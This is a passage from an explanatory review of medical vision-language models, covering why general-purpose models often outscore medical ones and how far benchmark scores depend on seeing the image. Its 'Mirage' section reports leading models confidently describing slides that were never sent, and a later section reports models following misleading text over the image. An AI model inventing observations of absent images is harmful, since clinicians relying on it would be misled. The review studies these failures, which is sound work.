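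*Sage-Med* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports a similar pattern in a much larger comparison. Across 10 families of models, the largest member beat the smallest by 12.4 points on text-only reasoning but by only 4.3 on image understanding. General-purpose models that reason before answering did 16 points better on knowledge-heavy image questions than those that don't, but the two groups averaged 48.1% and 47.6% on 22 tests of perception. These are correlations between very different models. Four pairs of Qwen3-VL models come closer to a controlled test, since the two models in each pair have the same size and starting point. The versions trained to reason did better on knowledge and reasoning but worse on image understanding.

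In *OctoMed*, Ossowski, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 100,000 medical examples, one to answer immediately and the other to write out its reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 65.5 | 63.3 |
| Image reasoning | 23.1 | 38.2 |
| Text only | 29.2 | 52.2 |

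Reasoning helped a lot on questions that needed it and slightly hurt plain recognition, though on MESSIDOR2, a set of retinal photographs, it lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 53.7%.

But reasoning does not explain every lead. *Sage-Med* also tested how well models can find a target in a medical image and draw a box around it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 64.3%, while no medical model scored above 5.7%. The other general-purpose reasoning models averaged 7.8%, so something other than reasoning probably explains GPT-6.2 Sol's score.

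### Medical material in general training data

General-purpose models train on web pages and books, which include medical articles, textbooks, exam questions and scans. They may therefore have had a good deal of medical training already, and more of it would add less than one might expect. If this explanation is right, medical training should help least with published knowledge and most with images that rarely appear on the public web.

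Google seems to have reasoned this way when it continued MedGemma's pretraining. It added medical images but no extra medical text, because Gemma's original data were already broad and very large. The results fit this reasoning, since MedGemma gained most over Gemma on retinal photographs and tissue samples, for which Google had large private collections, and very little on MedXpertQA's exam-style questions.

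Some general-purpose models have been deliberately trained on medical data. Xu and colleagues note that InternVL's training included large amounts of medical image data. In their tests, InternVL3-8B averaged 57.3% on seven medical benchmarks, ahead of the medical HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B at 54.2% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 52.0%. A later InternVL model also beat every medical model at classifying whole images in MMBU. The medical data, and not only the broad training, may have contributed to these results.

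These comparisons are all correlational. Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled ablation, leaving out one kind of data at a time from the last stage of Lingshu-7B's training. They measured the scores themselves, and these differ from the scores of Liu and colleagues.

| Training data | MMMU, medical part | SLAKE | PathVQA | PMC-VQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 50.6 | 67.2 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 22.3 |
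| Everything (Lingshu-7B) | 54.0 | 83.1 | 61.9 | 56.3 | 26.7 |
| No medical images | 54.1 | 69.0 | 45.2 | 56.2 | 25.6 |
| No general images | 51.4 | 83.6 | 62.1 | 54.5 | 26.0 |
| No medical text | 50.9 | 82.4 | 60.2 | 54.8 | 24.0 |
| No general text | 53.3 | 83.6 | 61.4 | 55.5 | 25.9 |

When trained without medical images, Lingshu lost almost all of its gain on PathVQA and most of it on SLAKE, but lost nothing on MMMU. When trained without general images, it did worse on MMMU and PMC-VQA, perhaps because those tests include charts and other figures that are rare in medical image collections. The 2.6-point drop on MMMU is only about four questions, though, so it could be luck. Removing just 173,000 medical text examples lowered Lingshu's MedXpertQA score by 2.7 points, more than removing 2.7 million examples with medical images did.

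So general data can help a medical model. Xu and colleagues found that their general image examples contained nearly as much medical vocabulary as their medical ones. But the ablation only covers data added late in training. Measuring how much a base model benefits from the medical pages in its original data would require training it twice, once with those pages and once without, which would be extremely expensive for a large model.

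### Image features that carry over

An encoder trained on ordinary pictures learns to detect edges, textures and shapes. Medical images contain these too. A fracture, for instance, often appears as a dark line across a bright bone. If general features are good enough, a linear probe of a general-purpose model should do well on medical images.

In an early test, researchers showed medical images to Flamingo-80B, an open general-purpose VLM from Hugging Face, with a plain prompt such as "What can you see on this radiological image?" They trained linear probes on the model's internal vectors, and did the same with a small version of CLIP.

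| Task | Measure | CLIP | Flamingo-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bowel tissue | F1 | 0.764 | 0.892 |
| Benign or malignant cells | F1 | 0.797 | 0.870 |
| Benign or malignant skin lesion | AUC | 0.834 | 0.885 |
| Most advanced diabetic eye disease | AUC | 0.883 | 0.949 |
| Glaucoma | AUC | 0.716 | 0.868 |

On bowel tissue, Flamingo also slightly beat the 0.877 scored by PLIP, a medical model trained on pathology images from Twitter. This shows that general features can transfer well, but it is weak evidence that broad training beats medical training. CLIP is also a general-purpose model, so only the comparison with PLIP tests broad training against medical training. The classifiers also had many labels to learn from, including those for 100,000 tissue images and more than 73,000 retinal photographs. Flamingo still had difficulty with subtle disease, with an AUC of only 0.629 for mild diabetic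 eye disease. Its encoder had learned from over two billion web images, some of which were probably medical, so this explanation is hard to separate from the previous one.

Swapping encoders within a single model tests this more directly. In the encoder comparison where plain CLIP did best, Zhang and colleagues gave every version the same 20-billion-parameter language model and the same million image-text pairs. They trained the connector and the language model but kept the encoder fixed, so the result depended on the features it had already learned. They suggest that CLIP's broad training gives it a more robust starting point. But the encoders also differ in size and image resolution, and medical encoders did better in two other comparisons: BiomedCLIP in LLaVA-Med, and MedSigLIP against SigLIP.

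Training one encoder across several medical fields seems to do little harm to its performance in each. Google compared MedSigLIP, which covers several fields, with its own single-field encoders. On chest X-rays, without further training, MedSigLIP averaged an AUC of 0.844 and the specialised encoder 0.824, even though the specialised encoder received much larger images. On skin conditions, MedSigLIP led by 0.881 to 0.843 with a linear probe, and on pathology it trailed by 0.878 to 0.897.

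### Poor captions and the training loss

Many medical VLMs learn from figures in journal articles, whose captions often describe the image poorly. A caption might read "Chest X-ray of a 54-year-old man six weeks after surgery". Nobody could tell from the X-ray that the surgery was six weeks ago, and the caption may not mention fluid that is plainly visible. A model trained on many such captions learns to write like a medical journal and may learn to state things the image doesn't show.

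The usual training method doesn't prevent this. Training minimises the next-token loss, which measures how much probability the model gave to each token of the correct text:

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | image, prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over all N tokens in the caption or answer, and yᵢ is the token at position i. When Google fine-tuned MedGemma, it calculated the loss only on the answer, not on the image or the prompt. The loss is low if the model gives each token a high probability, whether it bases that probability on the image or on how such sentences are usually worded.

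Take an invented caption of ten words. Nine are routine and one gives the side of the body, "left" or "right". At first the model gives each correct word a probability of 0.5, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the routine words to 0.9, while the model still guesses the side:

L = (9 × 0.105 + 0.693) / 10 ≈ 0.16

The loss has fallen by three-quarters, but the model is no better at interpreting images. If it had learned to recognise the side perfectly and nothing else, the loss would have fallen only to 0.62. The model can reduce its loss even on the key word, the side, without using the image. If 80% of the captions contain "left", always giving "left" a probability of 0.8 cuts the average loss on the side word from 0.69 to 0.50.

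Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, tested whether training through text limits the image encoder. They fine-tuned two medical VLMs to answer classification questions in words, then took out the encoders and trained them directly to choose a category. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images | ShizhenGPT-7B: VLM | ShizhenGPT-7B: encoder alone | MedGemma 1.5 4B: VLM | MedGemma 1.5 4B: encoder alone |
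|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 86.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 93.3 |
| Chest CT | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 89.1 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 73.7 | 88.3 | 70.0 | 85.2 |

The encoders did much better on chest X-rays when they were trained to classify directly. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the text-generation objective, and they found that fine-tuning the encoder as part of the whole VLM made almost no difference. However, direct training also removes the language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Routine wording is unlikely to explain the gap, since a classification answer has so few words. The result does show that an encoder can be capable of much more than the finished VLM achieves with it.

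Ossowski and colleagues provide better evidence about the data. They trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on their own collection and on three older medical datasets. The older datasets, which included LLaVA-Med's training data, brought only marginal gains, and on reasoning questions the models trained on them never outperformed the original base model. This fits the idea that poor data are to blame, but it doesn't show that bad captions are the cause, because the researchers used each dataset's original training settings and the datasets also differ in size, subject and whether they include worked reasoning.

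Developers now clean their data heavily. Google kept only single-panel images from one large collection of journal figures. Zhang and colleagues removed images with software windows or printed text and used language models to find misleading numbers. *Sage-Med*'s developers kept roughly 94 million of 233 million candidate records for the first stage of training and rewrote captions that described an image badly. More cleaning is not always better, though. Ossowski and colleagues tried three ways of filtering the questions in PMC-VQA by difficulty. All three sped up early learning, but none clearly beat the unfiltered data in the end.

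Another approach is to write new text from reliable labels. Xu and colleagues made 1.1 million such examples, many of them from images that already had a diagnosis or an outlined abnormality. Leaving these examples out lowered Lingshu's score on OmniMedVQA from 82.9 to 71.6. Part of that difference may come from familiarity, because OmniMedVQA's questions also come from templates applied to labelled images. The content of the data may also matter more than the amount, which could help explain the weak link in MMBU between the amount of medical data and a model's success.

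### Further training can erode earlier skills

Training a model on new material changes the same parameters that hold its existing skills, so the model can lose some of those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It can lower medical scores too, because answering a medical question also requires following instructions, reading text and reasoning.

An illustration with a single parameter, t, shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss on general skills is t², which is lowest at t = 0, and the loss on medical skills is (t − 1)², which is lowest at t = 1. A medical test depends 80% on general skills and 20% on medical ones:

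test loss = 0.8t² + 0.2(t − 1)²

| Model | t | General part | Medical part | Test loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Specialised | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Trained on the same 80:20 mixture | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The specialised model has nearly perfected its medical skills but does far worse on the test. Medical training helps up to t = 0.4, but beyond that the model does worse than it would have with none. If medical skills counted for 80% of the test, though, the specialised model would have the lowest loss of the three. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real models have billions of parameters and can often learn something new without losing much of what they already know.

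Google found that MedGemma scored lower than its base model, Gemma, on MMLU Pro, a general exam with 12,032 text questions. The 4B model scored 39.1%, compared with 43.6% for its base model, and the text-only 27B model scored 60.2%, compared with 67.5%. With so many questions, chance cannot explain these gaps, but Google took the Gemma scores from earlier work, so slight differences in testing could have contributed. MedGemma lost hardly anything on Global MMLU Lite, another general test, and Google describes the losses as minor.

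Other studies link forgetting to worse medical performance. The clearest case is LLaVA-Med, whose performance collapsed after it learned only to write captions. Ossowski and colleagues' ablation may contain another. Before training on 100,000 medical examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.2% on the image reasoning questions and 48.1% on the text-only ones. The copy trained on those examples to answer immediately scored 23.1% and 29.2%. The training seems to have made the model worse at medicine, though some of the drop may come from the lack of reasoning at test time.

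In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), fine-tuning a language model on 32,000 medical reasoning examples made it worse at mathematics and less likely to correct its own mistakes. A training method that reduced this forgetting also produced better medical scores. The comparison was controlled, but the model did not take images as input.

For VLMs, *Med-CMR* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. It found that medical models wrote plausible diagnostic descriptions but often missed fine visual details, and attributed this to a decline in general reasoning after medical training. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* suggests that fine-tuning can add medical knowledge but make a model less robust. Both infer forgetting by comparing finished models, so other differences between the models could explain the results.

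Medical models can also forget earlier medical skills. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on Harvard-FairVLMed, a set of eye images with clinical notes, and then on PathVQA's tissue images. When retested on the eye images, the model had forgotten much more with ordinary low-rank tuning than with the paper's own method, which lost 5% after 15 rounds on PathVQA. A hospital that tunes a model for one department should therefore retest it for the others.

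### How developers limit forgetting

The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing some data of the original kind into the new training. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested it in a controlled experiment outside medicine. Further training on narrow image-recognition tasks cut a VLM's scores from 65.3 to 48.7 on AI2D, a test of diagrams, and from 42.4 to 20.4 on DocVQA, a test of documents. Mixing general and narrow data from the start of instruction tuning let the model learn the narrow tasks and keep most of its general ability.

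Two other studies support replay. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found that VLMs tuned for reasoning forgot general knowledge, and that combining replay with adjusted training rewards preserved that knowledge and improved their reasoning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay works better if training also penalises the model for changing the probabilities it used to give on the old data. It also found that a model's capacity is limited and that some forgetting remains however well replay works.

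Developers of medical models differ in how much replay they use and when. Google gave medical data a weight of 2% when training MedGemma's encoder, using SigLIP's original data for the rest, and a weight of 10% when training the language model. *Doctor Sun* (2025), a bilingual medical VLM, trained first on about 300,000 medical examples alone, then on 250,000 examples, of which 80% were general. Its developers argue that this uses less computing power than mixing the data throughout, but the model has to recover what it lost in the first stage.

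Low-rank tuning (LoRA) is another option. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small text model on several tasks in a row. Forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA (59.5% vs. 64.5%), because LoRA also limited how much the model learned. The eye-image experiment shows that LoRA doesn't always prevent forgetting.

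A third method lets all the parameters change but makes it costly to move the important ones:

loss = loss on new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts this idea to medical VLMs by protecting parameters according to their role, such as processing shapes or medical terms. The method reduced forgetting by up to 17.6% across five medical imaging datasets.

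### Outdated base models

General-purpose models keep improving while developers build a medical one, so a medical VLM can beat its own base model and still lose to the next general-purpose model from the same family. On whole images in MMBU, Qwen3-VL-8B closed most of the gap with OctoMed-7B. If this explanation is right, the same medical training should work on a newer base. It cannot explain why some medical models lose to their own base models.

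*Sage-Med* argues that one new generation of general-purpose models improves performance more than medical training does. The medical model ClinFusion-32B averaged 57.3%, compared with 53.9% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-32B, and scored higher on 31 of the 43 tests they shared. Another medical model, Hulu-Med-30B, averaged 56.2%, compared with 58.2% for the next-generation Qwen3.5-35B, and scored higher on only 12 of 45 tests. The conclusion is plausible, but the two medical models were trained differently, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of a new generation.

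Ossowski and colleagues tested the prediction by training three base models on their dataset. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B improved about as much on image classification as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. On reasoning, InternVL3.5 improved less than Qwen3-VL, probably because its developers had already trained it to reason. Medical training may therefore add less to a better base model, at least in reasoning.

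Other developers have also improved on recent base models. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) describes M³LLM, a model trained on the multi-panel journal figures that Google left out. It beat its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by 11.6 points on OmniMedVQA and by 6.7 points on the medical part of MMMU, though the MMMU difference is only 10 of 150 questions.

The Shanghai laboratory's own model, Sage-Med-Preview, started from the recent Intern-S2-Preview. It averaged 58.3% on 31 public image benchmarks, compared with 52.2% for the base model. On 13 private benchmarks from hospitals and other institutions, it averaged 57.7%, compared with 51.2% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its training data included private collections, some of which may resemble the private tests. GPT-6.2 Sol scored much higher on knowledge-heavy image questions (86.2% to 69.5%), where a stronger language model should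 help most.

### Training recipes that work

OctoMed and MedGemma show that medical training can produce large gains, in quite different ways. OctoMed relies on distillation. A stronger "teacher" model answers each training question 16 times and writes out its reasoning. Software discards every attempt with a wrong final answer, and the smaller model learns from those that remain:

training set = {(question, reasoning, answer) : answer is correct}

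DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher for text questions and GPT-4o for questions with images. The final dataset had over eight million examples, but only about 1.8 million different questions and 494,000 different images. This repetition helped in a controlled ablation on MedQA, where keeping up to 16 correct solutions per question instead of one raised the best score from 75.2% to 85.0%. Training on one type of question helped mainly with that type, and combining text, image reasoning and image classification did not reduce performance on any of them.

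| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OctoMed-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 48.1 | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| Image reasoning | 37.2 | 50.4 | 58.1 |
| Image classification | 30.5 | 67.3 | 54.0 |

OctoMed more than doubled its base model's score on image classification and beat its own teacher. One reason is that the correct labels filtered out the teacher's mistakes. Another is that its training included other images from some of the datasets it was tested on, such as BCSS and MESSIDOR2. That may be why its gains were less consistent in MMBU, which tried to avoid familiar datasets.

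The filter is also weak because it checks the answer but not the reasoning. A teacher that guessed at random among five options would get at least one of 16 attempts right 97% of the time. Some of the reasoning that OctoMed learned may therefore describe things that GPT-4o did not detect in the image.

MedGemma's training changed more of the model, starting with the encoder. The language model then had to adapt to the encoder's new output for both general and medical images. Google therefore continued pretraining on both, going through the medical data about five times, and chose the version that did best on medical validation tests. Google did not publish a version trained without replay (mixing in general data), so we can't tell from MedGemma's results alone how much replay contributed. The controlled experiments outside medicine suggest that it helped.

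A good training recipe matters most when people use the model as released. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned five medical VLMs and their base models on the same three classification tasks. On average, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B then scored 1.4 points higher than its base model, Lingshu-7B 1.3, MedGemma 1.5 4B 1.2 and ShizhenGPT-7B 0.6, while MedGemma 4B scored 1.7 points lower. Judging by the scores, the test sets had about 150, 203 and 624 images, so all five differences could be due to chance. A hospital with enough labelled images for a single classification task may get similar results from fine-tuning either kind of model.

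## How much of a test score depends on seeing the image?

On several well-known tests, general-purpose models keep about half to three-quarters of their score when they receive no images. Some of that comes from lucky guesses, and the rest from clues in the questions, medical knowledge or having seen the test before. Writing the questions carefully can bring scores without images down to about chance. Nobody has yet shown that such shortcuts explain why general-purpose models often beat medical ones, because the best-known studies removed the images only for general-purpose models.

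Suppose a question describes a lifelong smoker who is coughing up blood, shows a chest X-ray and offers five diagnoses, including lung cancer. A model could pick lung cancer from the history alone, so the right answer wouldn't show that it can read an X-ray. An image-removal test checks how much a model relies on the images by asking it the same questions with and without them.

### Describing images that nobody sent

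For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to leading general-purpose models with no image attached. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both listed the structures they had supposedly seen. The paper calls such an answer a mirage if the model expresses no doubt and does not mention the missing image. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over 20 subject categories, and most reached 90 to 100% when the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence.

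If an upload failed, a model could mislead a clinic by describing an image it never received. But the same model may still use a real image when it receives one. Finding out how much images matter requires comparing test scores with and without them.

### Accuracy without the images

Asadi and colleagues tested four general-purpose models on six benchmarks, including VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA and MicroVQA, a test about microscope images. For each model and benchmark, they calculated a mirage score:

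mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of MedXpertQA's 2,000 image questions correctly without the images (877 questions) and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them, is therefore 67%. The average score across all the models and benchmarks was 70 to 80%.

The table shows the results for three of the models, calculated from the published counts. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU.

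| Test | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Gain from images (points) | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 | 0.67 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 16.7 | 0.75 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 39.9 | 0.49 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 18.6 | 0.71 |
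| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 36.7 | 0.47 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 28.1 | 0.63 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 18.4 | 0.73 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 36.4 | 0.55 |

Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images in every case they tested. That does not hold in these published counts, where Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them on both MedXpertQA and MicroVQA. The nine mirage scores also average only 0.63, below the reported average of 70 to 80%. The reported average covers another model and three more benchmarks, which could explain part of the difference, and the counts may come from a separate run.

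The mirage score also ignores guessing. MedXpertQA's questions have five options, so a model that knows nothing should still get 20% right. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level c from both accuracies:

share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

For GPT-5.1 on MedXpertQA, the chance-corrected ratio is (43.9 − 20) / (65.5 − 20) = 0.53, so without images the model kept about half of its above-chance score, compared with two-thirds of its raw score. The correction matters even more for yes-or-no questions. A model that is right 70% of the time with images and guesses at random without them has an uncorrected mirage score of 0.71, although it uses no shortcut.

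Still, 43.9% is far above the 20% expected from guessing. Some of these answers may reflect sound medical knowledge. Of MedXpertQA's image questions, 1,199 ask for a diagnosis, 448 are about treatment, and 353 are about basic science. A model may be able to answer many of the treatment and basic science questions from the text.

The wording of the prompt affects the result too. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suspect that a model picks up more hidden patterns when it behaves as though it had an image. If they are right, a test that asks models to guess will underestimate how many questions they can answer without images.

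### A text-only model that beat radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues tested a small language model that cannot take images as input, the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They first fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On ReXVQA's private test questions, the model outperformed all the leading VLMs in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

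The model could not have seen any X-rays, so it must have learned patterns linking ReXVQA's questions to their answers. For example, if test writers often describe true findings in more detail than false ones, a model can learn to choose the more detailed option. The model is unlikely to have memorised the test questions, because the test set was private and Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

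But this does not prove that the leading VLMs used the same patterns. The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions of exactly this kind, unlike the radiologists and, as far as anyone knows, the other models. A better comparison would fine-tune two copies of one VLM on the same questions, one with the images and one without.

### Filtering out the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to make benchmarks depend more on the images. It has three basic steps:

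1. Ask every model in the comparison all the questions without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

The filter removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, without the optional extra step of training a text-only model to find more questions to remove. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after filtering.

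| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

It is tempting to read these drops as the part of each score that never depended on images. That would be a mistake, because the filter would remove many questions even from a perfect benchmark. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

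1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

So B-Clean would discard about half of a test in which every question needed the image.

B-Clean can also lower a model's score when the model hasn't used a shortcut. For example, suppose a model can read the images for 500 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the other 500. If it guesses 100 of those correctly, it scores 60%. Without images, it guesses on all 1,000 questions. It makes the same 100 correct guesses and gets another 100 right on questions it could have answered from the image. B-Clean removes those 200 questions, and the model answers 400 of the remaining 800 correctly, or 50%. It reads images as well as before, but its score falls because B-Clean removed every question it had guessed correctly.

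GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA may be an example of this effect. The model scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, though with only 240 questions the gap could be due to chance.

The ranking changed on two of the three tests, each time because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. On MedXpertQA the swap means little, since the two were 0.4 points apart before the filter and two points apart after it. But on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead, which is more than chance would usually produce. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

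### Changing the options and the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked more closely at where the clues are, using image questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | *JAMA*, with images | *JAMA*, without | *NEJM*, with images | *NEJM*, without |
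|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 |

The *JAMA* questions hardly tested GPT-5's ability to interpret images, since its score fell by less than four points without them. Three clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks also judged that most *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text.

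Gu and colleagues then selected 175 *NEJM* questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the images and 37.7% without, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer. Its large drop on *NEJM* without images may therefore partly reflect refusals rather than better use of images.

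To find the source of the remaining clues, researchers replaced the wrong options with other plausible ones. Replacing all four lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 20.0%, exactly what guessing among five options would give. The original wrong options must have helped the model, either because it had memorized the questions or because it could recognize which options were decoys. With images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, so the new options were probably easier to rule out using the image.

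Replacing one wrong option with "unknown" raised GPT-5's accuracy without images to 42.9%. Gu and colleagues suggest that models exploit patterns of elimination. A simpler explanation is that a model can ignore "unknown" and choose among four options instead of five, which raises the chance level from 20% to 25%.

The researchers also swapped some images for ones that supported a different option, and GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as a failure to follow the new image, which implies that they counted the new option as correct. If so, GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time, much more often than a model that ignored images would. The test therefore shows that GPT-5 uses the images, but unreliably.

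Topol (2026), one of the researchers, announced on 26 June 2026 that *Nature Medicine* had published the study, and concluded that the models were "not ready". But the strongest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and by June other researchers were testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The results don't show how well those newer models use images. Asadi and colleagues' counts suggest that some models have improved, since Gemini 3 Pro gained about twice as much from the images as Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three tests. The age of the models matters less for judging the benchmarks, because if GPT-5 could answer a question without the image, a newer model may be able to as well.

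### When the text is misleading

Relying on the text is dangerous when the text is wrong. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley and Manrai, 2023) tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama-3.2-90B and the medical model LLaVA-Med on 1,014 medical cases with images, varying the amount of accompanying text. Every model became more accurate as the text became more informative, while people interpreting the images did not.

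Even a mild suggestion of the wrong diagnosis made the models much less accurate, including on cases they had previously solved from the image alone. This is stronger evidence that text can override an image than an image-removal test provides, because the models still had the image and had already interpreted it correctly in those cases. Medical training did not protect LLaVA-Med from relying on text. However, the models are old, and one medical model is too few to tell whether medical VLMs are generally easier or harder to mislead than general-purpose ones.

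### Questions that need the image

Some benchmark makers have written questions that reveal much less about the answer. For *MMBU*, annotators had to base each question on something visible in the image and could not include disease names or hints that a growth was malignant. The team then tested five models with downloadable weights on the closed questions, with and without the images. Random guessing would score 0.18.

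| Model | Type | With images (F1) | Without images (F1) | Gain | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General-purpose | 0.405 | 0.211 | 0.194 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | General-purpose | 0.383 | 0.226 | 0.157 | 0.59 |
| OctoMed-7B | Medical | 0.361 | 0.161 | 0.200 | 0.45 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Medical | 0.309 | 0.201 | 0.108 | 0.65 |
| MedGemma 4B | Medical | 0.299 | 0.110 | 0.189 | 0.37 |

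Without images, the five models averaged 0.182, almost exactly chance, which is good evidence that people can write medical questions that need the image. The mirage score can be misleading, though. MedGemma 1.5's mirage score of 0.65 is close to GPT-5.1's on MedXpertQA, even though MedGemma 1.5 did only slightly better than guessing without images.

The average may hide some shortcuts because unreadable replies and refusals count as wrong. This scoring would explain why MedGemma 4B scored well below chance. A model that refused some questions and found clues in others could also score near 0.18. The team did not run this test on the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5, which might find clues that the smaller ones missed.

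On open questions, which list no answer options, removing the images lowered Qwen3-VL's score from 0.117 to 0.016 but OctoMed's only from 0.048 to 0.045. This suggests OctoMed made almost no use of the images on these questions.

In *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected radiology teaching cases, each with several images and five possible diagnoses, and filtered out those that were too easy to solve from the text. Four large text-only models tried each question, and the researchers removed the 1,074 that all four got right. They removed another 180 using four smaller models fine-tuned for the task. They also found that the right answer was the longest option in more than half of the cases, compared with the one in five expected by chance. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher on those questions, so the researchers removed many of them.

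This filter is less drastic than B-Clean because it removes a question only if all four text-only models get it right. Most of those models are also not among the ones being compared, so the filter does not systematically remove the questions each competitor guessed correctly by luck. But it keeps questions that as many as three of the four can answer without the images. In the final test of 720 cases, accuracy rose steadily as models received more of the images, which confirms that the images matter.

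### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Without the relevant image, a model's response depends on its default behavior. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-VL-32B or MedGemma 1.5 4B gave an answer about a finding, it was "no", so their accuracy without a real X-ray depended only on how often "no" was right. Gemma often declined to answer when given the cat photograph, and responded that the picture contained no chest.

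Refusals to answer can distort other image-removal tests too. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested models on Italian clinical questions. Lotfinia and colleagues report that substituting a blank image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25% and three other models' by less than 10%. GPT-4o may have used the images more, but it may also have refused more often, as it did in Gu and colleagues' test.

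To avoid this problem, Lotfinia and colleagues gave the models a real X-ray from another patient. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, and looked only at the questions that a model had first answered correctly. They then made two swaps. In one, the new patient had the opposite answer. If the first patient had fluid around the lung, the second did not, so a model that reads the image should change its answer. In the other, both patients had the same answer, so the model should keep it. The difference between the two rates of change shows how far the model follows the finding rather than irrelevant details of the picture:

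swap score = % changed after an opposite-answer swap − % changed after a same-answer swap

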